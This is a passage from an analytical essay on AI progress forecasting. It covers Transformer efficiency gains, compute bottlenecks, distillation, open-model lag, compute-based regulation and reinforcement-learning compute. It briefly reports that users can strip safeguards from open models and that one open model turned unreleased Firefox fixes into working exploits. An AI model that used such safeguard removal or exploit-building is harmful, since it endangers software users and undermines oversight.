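s = log 4.1 / log 30 ≈ 0.42

If the same exponent held up to 10^23 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude above the first measurement, the gain would be

6.3 × 10^(8 × 0.42) ≈ 14,000

Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to all of their runs rather than to two points, and extended them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for leading models in 2023. They also counted a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. The 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues had favored bigger models, but DeepMind's 2022 work on Chinchilla showed that developers should increase both equally. The two rules give similar results at around 10^20 FLOP, and beyond that the Chinchilla rule saves increasing amounts of compute.

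The paper's 2026 revision lowered the total by about half:

| Efficiency gain over an LSTM | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| At about 10^15 FLOP | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| At about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26× | 29× |
| At the compute of leading models in 2017 | 91× | 77× |
| Total for 2012–2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| – from the Transformer, sized by the 2020 rule | 725× | 352× |
| – from the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 3.7× |
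| – from everything else | 2.6× | 2.6× |

In both the 2025 and 2026 versions, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for nearly 90% of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is 2.23× a year in the 2025 version and about 2.1× in the 2026 version, not far below the 2.7× that Ho and Besiroglu's team estimated.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

These totals depend heavily on the exponent. In the two-point calculation, s = 0.3 would give a gain of about 1,600× at 10^23 FLOP, and s = 0.5 would give 63,000×. A second measurement of 20× instead of 26× would have given about 3,300×. In the 2026 version, the estimated α is 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so s is about 0.39. Gundlach and colleagues report that widening the gap between the two α values by 25% raises the total from 3,360× to 35,860×, and narrowing it by 25% lowers the total to 485×. That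 range includes the 22,000× they set out to explain, but totals near its low end would leave most of that gain unexplained.

Ho's reply for Epoch AI, which discusses the 2025 version, raises the same concern. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation across more than five orders of magnitude, and the size of the effect may change with scale. Even 10^23 is far below the frontier, since GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have spent years tuning Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Earlier studies they cite disagree. One found little difference in exponents between Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids, while another, on speech, found that Transformers scaled better than LSTMs.

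Ho also objects that the paper took its figure for data from other studies and left out post-training. He points out that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains can't explain. I think this is his best objection, although it applies only to pre-training compute, because developers were also using more compute for later stages of training.

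Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that today's leading models gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but 0% when compared with Transformers of otherwise modern design, because both benefit equally from the steeper line. A forecast that starts from the Transformers of 2020, as Cotra's did, already includes the steeper line, so adding a rate of software progress that includes the switch from LSTMs would count part of the gain twice. The 2.7× estimate, which covers 2012 to 2023, may have this problem. The estimates of 6× to 16× from models of the past few years do not, since those models are nearly all Transformers. So the switch from LSTMs may help explain why software progress looked fast in the past, but it can't explain why it looks even faster now.

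### Other gains that grow with scale

Other improvements might also save more compute at larger scales. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input. Gundlach and colleagues assumed these save a constant 2×. Forethought cites two other papers, one estimating a saving of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but both papers find that the saving increases with compute.

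Forethought also used the 2025 figures to ask what would have happened without the growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency at the frontier improved 21,400-fold over an LSTM, which is a doubling about every seven months. If developers had never trained with more than 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155×, a doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of it would have come from the switch to Transformers. (The 2025 version of the paper gives only 20× at this scale, but this is hard to square with its own measurement of 26× at a smaller one.)

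Some gains may shrink with scale. A paper cited by Forethought found that filtering training data helps small models but eventually hurts large ones. The data gains measured in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, may therefore be smaller at larger scales. The experiment is a small version of the test that Beren Millidge proposed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). It trained combinations of a typical model design and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, using equal compute, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by 12× compared with the oldest, and the newest design reduced it by 3.7×. Changing both together gave an improvement of 1.57× a year.

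That is the best available estimate of how fast pre-training improves when compute stays fixed, and it covers the period after the switch to Transformers. It is close to the 1.7× that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. But it leaves out post-training, data written by AI and data from human experts, and according to the paper, larger runs would probably show bigger gains from model design. The paper also suggests that better designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. Training can become unstable or run out of memory as models grow, and many innovations removed these obstacles without saving any FLOP. An estimate of compute savings doesn't include this benefit, even though developers could not have used the extra chips without these innovations.

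### Compute for experiments

Developers need compute to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Small tests can also understate an idea's value. The Transformer's advantage in a tiny test was only about 6×, and other designs might do worse than the existing one in small tests but better in large ones. Forethought adds that more compute makes good ideas easier to recognize. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so a researcher would need less skill to notice the improvement.

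Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker worked out what this would mean for a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They used METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete half the time. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is the level of algorithms and C is training compute:

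growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here growth means yearly growth on a logarithmic scale, and γ measures how much longer tasks get as effective compute rises. Because research compute is the only input to better algorithms in this model, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as research compute. If training and research compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

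Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of time horizons, since software slows down along with the chips.

One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, under which growth slows after about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. In the slowdown scenario, it would do so in 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

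The model makes one testable prediction. For AI models built with the same software, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for each family. This was tested on two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with time horizons mostly inferred from scores on other tests. One shared slope fitted well, explaining 91% of the variation within each group of scores, or 95% after an adjustment for how the AI models divided compute between size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattens a little at the top, and if that is real, the delays would be longer.

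This test supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but the forecast also depends on research compute driving software progress, which the test doesn't cover. The rest of the evidence is that compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and two steady trends will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Cost forecasts had the same problem with time and cumulative production.

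Recent data fit the model less well. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had increased about sixfold in nine months. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, they would have increased about 2.4-fold. This fits the model only if the growth rate of research and training compute roughly doubled, although the largest training runs were barely growing at the time. Developers may have used much more compute for experiments and post-training, but they haven't published enough to check. METR also warns that people overstate the precision of time horizon measurements.

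Whitfill and his co-authors relaxed their strongest assumption by letting human researchers contribute to software progress too. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. So in their model compute is responsible for about 90% of progress, even though the separate rate of software growth is similar to other estimates.

### Whether researchers can do without more compute

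The result would change if better ideas could make up for a shortage of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is greater than 1, enough extra research labor can keep progress going on a fixed stock of chips, but if σ is less than 1, the chips limit research output, however many people or AI systems work on it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between the two from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted strongly toward compute. The resulting estimate, σ ≈ 2.6, suggests that each input can replace the other.

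They then counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Leading models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, but companies did not shift toward labor. On this measure σ is about zero, which means that adding researchers can't make up for running fewer experiments.

The data do little to distinguish the two estimates. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which the near-zero estimate depends on. Whitfill's paper on time horizons assigns training a tenth of the combined compute, rather than three quarters. I therefore wouldn't put much weight on either estimate.

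*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that researchers might escape the compute bottleneck by getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, working on methods that need less compute, or finding improvements that need no experiments. Software progress would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But Whitfill and Wu note that better software makes the largest models more powerful by the same factor, so the number of experiments researchers can run at that scale does not change. Ho suspects that the other approaches are hard, since researchers would otherwise have used them already, but concedes that a very large number of capable AI researchers might succeed where people have not.

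*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI is to sustaining its own progress without more chips or people. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Progress would keep accelerating if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper roughly estimates that the gain per point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, and is rising. It also notes that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in compute. In a separate note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors say that the evidence for bottlenecks in compute, data or experiments is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a rapid acceleration.

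### What this does to the weight of compute

Scale-dependent gains weaken premise 3 because the weight formula counts them as software progress. With compute growing 3.6× a year and s = 0.39, the steeper line alone adds a gain of 3.6^0.39 ≈ 1.6× a year relative to an LSTM. If total software progress is 3.0× a year, counting this gain as compute instead raises compute's weight from 54% to about 75%.

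| What counts as compute's contribution | Weight of compute |
|---|---|
| Only the growth in training compute | 54% |
| Also the gain from the Transformer's steeper line | About 75% |
| Also the effect of research compute, in the model of Whitfill and his co-authors | About 90% |

Cotra's 80% looks reasonable in this table, but her forecast still used the wrong growth rate for software. If efficiency gains came from scaling up, fast growth in compute should have led her to expect fast software progress, but she assumed 1.3× a year. Even the 1.57× measured with fixed compute is higher, and it excludes gains from post-training. The defense therefore works for forecasters who extend the combined trend, and works better for those who model software progress as dependent on compute. It does not help a forecaster who treats software as a separate input and gives it too low a rate.

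Whether efficiency gains depend on more compute matters most when compute growth slows. In the earlier example, where compute growth falls from 3.6× to 1.5× a year, forecasts of effective compute growth ranged from 2.1× to 4.5× a year. If the steeper line accounts for part of the 3.0× a year for software, as in the 75% case, software growth slows to about 2.1× and effective compute grows about 3.2×. If research compute matters as much as Whitfill and his co-authors assume, effective compute growth would be close to 2.1×. Under OpenAI's spending projections, these forecasts would begin to diverge after 2028.

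## Distillation and small models

Small models seem comparable to the microcomputer. A model that runs on one gaming chip can now match test scores that only the best systems reached about a year earlier. A forecaster who watches only the largest training runs could miss this progress, much as believers in Grosch's law missed the desktop computer. But developers often make small models by copying large ones, so the comparison depends on how the copying works and how much it saves.

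### How distillation works

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, a number that sets how sharply the model favors its top choice. Suppose a text begins "The vet examined the", and a large model, the teacher, gives "dog" a score of 4, "cat" a score of 2 and "car" a score of 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. At temperature 2 they are 67%, 24% and 9%.

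Ordinary training uses only the word that came next in the text. If that word was "dog", the model learns to raise the probability of "dog", but the example contains no information about whether "cat" makes more sense than "car". The teacher's probabilities include this information. A higher temperature makes it easier to see, because "cat" and "car" together get a third of the probability instead of about 13%.

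The smaller model, the student, learns by reducing a loss, which is a number that measures its error:

L = (1 − λ) × L_text + λ × L_teacher

L_text = −ln q(actual next word)

L_teacher = −τ² × Σ_i p_i ln q_i

In these formulas p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and λ sets how much the teacher counts. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker learning signal at high temperatures. For example, two students might both give "dog" 87%, while one gives "cat" 12% and "car" 2%, like the teacher, and the other reverses them. L_text is 0.14 for both. At temperature 1, L_teacher is 0.44 for the first student and 0.64 for the second, so training corrects the second student even though it already had the right answer.

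Researchers don't agree on why this helps. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists several theories, including the information in the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers and a reduction of noise in learning. In the paper's experiments with language models, temperature 1 gave the best students. That is plausible for text, where many next words are reasonable and a teacher's probabilities are already spread out.

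DistilBERT, which Hugging Face released in 2019, is the standard early example. Its teacher was BERT, a language model Google had released the year before. DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters and kept 97% of BERT's score on a common set of language tests. Hugging Face trained it for about 90 hours on eight chips, or 720 chip-hours. The often-quoted figure of 3% of the training compute is relative to RoBERTa, a more heavily trained version of BERT that took 1,024 chips for a day. Neither the 720 chip-hours nor the 3% includes the compute used to train BERT. DistilBERT began as a copy of every second layer of BERT, so it started with much of the benefit of that training.

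### Training on a teacher's answers

Most of what people now call distillation is a simpler method, in which a competitor collects a model's answers and trains on them as ordinary text. Competitors do this because companies that sell access to a model usually return text without the full list of probabilities. Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), calls the label inaccurate for this practice. The student sees one answer instead of the whole distribution it would see in true distillation, but that answer can include pages of step-by-step reasoning.

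Distillation can transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, to a smaller model using only around 4 billion tokens of R1's output. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so generating this output takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on it, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, takes about 8 × 10^20. The total is near 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the 4 × 10^24 that Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself. This understates the compute behind the student, because DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already pre-trained.

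Ho's essay gives the scores of these students on three tests: AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (easier mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
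| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A student with 1.5 billion parameters keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but very little of it on GPQA, where guessing gets 25%. A forecaster who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed by several orders of magnitude, while the GPQA results suggest a severalfold reduction.

After looking at a wider range of tests, Ho guesses that copying a stronger model cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers changed other things too, so this is an upper bound on the saving from copying. Another is that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do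 worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. He also thinks developers still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, because copied reasoning doesn't replace a model's own trial and error.

### When a teacher is worth having

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran the largest controlled study of true distillation they knew of. They trained teachers and students of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted an equation that predicts a student's error from its size, its training data and the teacher's error. The teacher's size and training data affected the student's error only by changing the teacher's error.

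The cost has three parts. Using the approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter per token,

total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and N_T are the sizes of student and teacher, D_S is the data for the student and D_T the data for the teacher. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, running it over the student's data costs 20 units for every 6 spent on training the student. Distillation then takes more than four times as much compute per token as ordinary training, even when someone else has paid for the teacher.

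Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training when the teacher already exists or has other uses and the student's compute is below a limit, which rises with the student's size. Above the limit, ordinary training does just as well or better. A developer who would have to train a teacher for only one student does better to train the small model directly.

Past some point, a better teacher can also make a small student worse, because the student can't imitate it well enough to benefit. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. A few students did better than their teachers. But under Busbridge and colleagues' equation, a student with unlimited size and data would exactly match its teacher, and no amount of distillation beat ordinary training with unlimited data.

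These results measure fairly small models' error in predicting ordinary web text, not how well a company can copy a reasoning model's answers. They do support the general point that distillation is worthwhile mainly because someone has already trained a large model for another reason.

### Capability per parameter

Distillation is only one way to make a small model better. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the combined effect of all of them. They trained a family of reference models and worked out how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's test scores. They call that its effective size. Its density is

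ρ = effective size / actual size

Among 29 open models, the highest density on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding followed ln ρ = A × t + B, where ρ is density and t is time in days. A was about 0.007, so density doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months, which is about 12× a year. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a later figure of 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025, or about 11× a year. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral's release. Some of the researchers work for ModelBest, which helped develop MiniCPM.

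This kind of density does not measure training compute. The reference models are all trained on a trillion tokens, so a developer who halves a model's parameters and doubles its training data can raise its density while using the same compute. Developers have moved in that direction. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1× a year since 2022. The densing law is therefore better evidence about the compute needed to run models than about the compute needed to train them.

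Xiao and colleagues also found that distilled models and pruned models (those with their least important parameters deleted) usually had lower density than the originals. So better data and training methods must account for much of the growth in density, which cannot come mainly from shrinking large models directly. This is the best evidence for the microcomputer comparison, but it is weaker than it looks because larger models wrote much of the better data.

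Facts seem to be an exception to the densing law. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. A year within a 500-year range takes about 9 bits to store. Other researchers have estimated that models hold 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so storing one such date takes roughly 2.5 to 4.5 parameters, however well the model is trained.

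Scores on these questions rose steadily with the logarithm of model size across 93 open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. If the densing law applied to facts, scores for models of a given size should have risen about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 open models, they rose 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li chose questions that reasoning wouldn't help answer, so the test shows that the model size needed for one part of ability isn't shrinking, but not how much that part matters. A small model can also look up such facts if it is connected to a search engine.

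For a while the most capable models were shrinking too. Each generation had been far larger than the last, but Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the leading models had fallen to about a tenth of the size of GPT-4, which had about 1.8 trillion parameters. If the shrinking had continued, it would have been a much closer parallel to the microcomputer. But Li estimates that several closed models of 2026 have more than 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of the largest open model in the sample. These estimates can be off by a factor of three either way.

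### From the frontier to one gaming chip

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Readers can use the parameter counts and GPQA scores in the data to pair small models with earlier leading models.

| Small model | Parameters | GPQA | Earlier leading model | GPQA | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
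| Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | 27 billion | 36% | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 31% | 12 months |
| Phi-4 (December 2024) | 15 billion | 57.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 54% | 6 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 32 billion | 74% | o1 (December 2024) | 75% | 7 months |
| Hunyuan 4B (August 2025) | 4 billion | 61% | o1-mini (September 2024) | 60% | 11 months |

Gemma 2 has about 1/67 as many parameters as GPT-4. People could run Gemma 2 at home a year after OpenAI released the version of GPT-4 in the table.

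Epoch AI warns that developers of small models may tune them for well-known tests, and these data show signs of it. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored higher than GPT-4 on GPQA in April 2024, but people preferred GPT-4's answers in blind comparisons. Hunyuan 4B is level with o1-mini on GPQA, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that depends more on knowledge, it scores 52%, about the same as Claude 2.1 from November 2023. The delay is 11 months on GPQA and about 20 on MMLU-Pro, as one would expect if reasoning is easier to fit into a small model than knowledge.

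A more recent case suggests that the delay has lasted. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time, so a compressed copy would fit on a gaming chip. Epoch AI gives it a score of 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier reached a similar score, 144.6, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 31, 2025, about 11 months earlier. But the interval around Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the uncertainty in this delay spans about nine months.

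### How far behind open models are

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run them. Most of the leading ones are not small. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that this is larger than the original GPT-4. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests that Moonshot selected and ran. Anyone with a rack of data-center chips can run it without Moonshot's permission.

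Several groups have measured how long open models take to match a closed model's score. Epoch AI uses its capability index, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. *How far behind are open models* (2026) uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a finding by the UK's AI safety institute on hacking ability.

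| Measurement | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capability index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, capability index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| UK institute, hacking | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
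| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The private tests deserve more trust, because developers can't train on unpublished questions. On public tests the delay is about half as long, which suggests that some open models owe part of their scores to training on the test questions. Private tests may in turn be biased against open models, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation would lower a model's score.

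The estimates in months can also hide a large gap in ability. Epoch AI's four-month delay corresponds to a gap of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the average rate. The GLM-5.2 figure is for the level that model had reached, and by then the best closed model was well ahead of GPT-5.4.

It is harder to say when open models became useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

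Costs have fallen along with the delay. DeepSeek-R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, and Xiao and colleagues calculate that the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level model fell 267-fold between January 2023 and late 2024. Gundlach and colleagues found a much slower decline of 5× to 10× a year.

### The prediction that open models would fall behind

*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction of "far more divergence ahead" between closed and open models. He wrote that open models were "pretty good" in 2024 but that this would probably change a lot within a couple of years, because nearly all important algorithmic progress was happening inside the leading companies, which had stopped publishing it.

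The mid-2026 review graded this prediction "wrong" because DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the best closed models and cost a fraction of the price. Qwen may be a poor example, because Alibaba sold access to an earlier model in that line, Qwen3-Max, without releasing its parameters.

One reader objected that open models are still far behind the frontier and that investors believe the closed companies have an advantage. The reviewer replied that open models have not faded, but agreed that the best models are all still closed and that a lead of a few months might be worth a great deal. The reviewer would withdraw the grade if open models trailed by more than about 18 months for two generations in a row.

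The timing also partly supports Aschenbrenner. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1, and has grown since. He predicted that growth, but he was wrong about the size of the gap and, for the first half-year, about its direction.

This is the clearest miss in any compute-based forecast, but it did not come from giving compute too much weight, since Aschenbrenner credited software with half of the progress. He wrongly assumed that software advances would stay inside the companies that invented them, when competitors could rediscover them, read about them or absorb some of them by training on a model's answers.

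### Whether a large model has to come first

Forecasts of who will have a capability, and at what price, go badly wrong if they ignore these effects. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than six months earlier and trained it with about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, by a speculative estimate. That is 11 times as much, yet GPT-5 scores only 1.8 points higher on the index. Software progress between the two releases would explain a factor of 1.7 at 3× a year, or 3 at 10× a year. The remaining factor of about four to seven could come from copying, waste in GPT-5's training or errors in the estimates. Ho's guess of several times for distillation is roughly consistent with that remainder, but one pair of models can't show that distillation was the cause.

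A forecaster who assumed that every company has equally good software and that effective compute grows 10.7× a year would expect a company with an eleventh of the leader's compute to be about 12 months behind. The actual delays are less than half that on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private tests. So the assumption that compute determines who keeps up seems to fit the popular public tests badly and the more reliable private tests passably.

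A developer who needs a stronger model's answers must wait for someone to train that model, and when that happens still depends on large training runs and on software progress at the frontier. The capability then fits on a gaming chip 6 to 12 months later. A compute-based forecast of the frontier can therefore be a good starting point for a forecast of small models, which is not true of a mainframe forecast in 1970.

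Engineers could design microcomputers without copying a mainframe, and the machines improved because engineers kept fitting more transistors onto a chip. That trend would have continued even if IBM had stopped building large machines. Designers did use larger computers as tools, and Paul Allen and Bill Gates wrote their first program for a microcomputer on a larger computer at Harvard. But a better mainframe in 1980 would not have made the microcomputers of 1981 any better.

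If the leading AI companies stopped training larger models, small ones would probably keep improving for a while, as developers finished copying what exists and found better data and methods. Nobody knows how long that would last, because nobody has measured how much of the densing law comes from larger models' output. Closed companies could create a similar situation by keeping their best models to themselves or selected customers, which Ho lists as a reason that distillation might stop working for their competitors. Small models would depend strongly on their teachers if open models then fell several years behind, but would be much more like microcomputers than they now appear if the delay stayed at several months.

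A large model also becomes more valuable when many small ones can learn from it. Busbridge and colleagues found that training a teacher model for only one student wastes compute, but training one that also serves customers and teaches a family of students may not. Cheap copying can therefore give companies a reason to keep building large models, as long as they control who copies them.

### Rules that count training compute

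Several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2025 California law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. These rules use compute as a proxy for capability, which makes them a practical example of giving it too much weight.

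GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts it above the European threshold. Kimi K2.5 is below it, along with DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, which all took between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index and the original GPT-4 scores 126. A fixed threshold becomes less meaningful at about the rate software improves. If software efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

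Counting the compute used for copying would not solve the problem. According to the preamble to the European law, the total should include computation spent on generating synthetic training data. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, writing the answers took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of a 10^25 FLOP threshold. The student's gains come from the teacher's training, which the count leaves out.

New York's legislature tried to close this gap with a bill it passed in June 2025, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model distilled from one of these using over $5 million of compute. But 10^21 FLOP of copying would have cost only about $10,000 even at the 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so a student copied at that scale could reach the $5 million threshold only if its earlier pre-training counts. An inspector would also have to know which teacher the developer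 used, and a company that collected answers without permission has no reason to admit it.

Compute thresholds are still useful for spotting new capabilities early. These are most likely to appear first in the largest training runs, which only a handful of companies can afford. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) warns that any capability at the frontier will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, and Semafor notes that users can strip the safeguards from an open model. A regulator who tests the largest models therefore gets several months' warning of what small ones will be able to do. Once small models have the same capabilities, the threshold no longer helps, because those models fall below it.

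## Compute spent after pre-training

Published figures for training compute mostly cover pre-training. Until about September 2024, pre-training typically took 100 times as much compute as post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That month OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for answering questions. Pre-training totals leave out both, so forecasters may have been tracking the wrong kind of compute.

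### Longer answers and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters and uses about 4 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, in which it tries an approach, checks the result and starts again when something is wrong, it uses 41 times as much. The reasoning lets it solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong, and the extra computation isn't counted in its training compute.

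Developers teach models to reason like this through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer many times, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. Suppose the same model makes 100 attempts at each of 100,000 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Writing a token and then training on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter, so the total is

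8 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^11 ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of R1's training compute. But with ten times as many problems, ten times as many attempts per problem and answers ten times as long, it would be 3 × 10^25, several times R1's total.

Outsiders know little about post-training compute. They can estimate pre-training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. To estimate the compute used for reinforcement learning, they would need the number of problems, the number of attempts and the length of each attempt, which developers rarely publish.

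Reinforcement learning may be a less productive use of compute than longer answers. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post, describes Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Each tenfold increase in compute would then yield half as much gain in reinforcement learning as in inference. According to the post, Epoch AI considers the data too limited, because Ord relied mainly on charts for OpenAI's o1 that had no numbers on the horizontal axis.

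### The 2024 acceleration

AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. The best score on Epoch's capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

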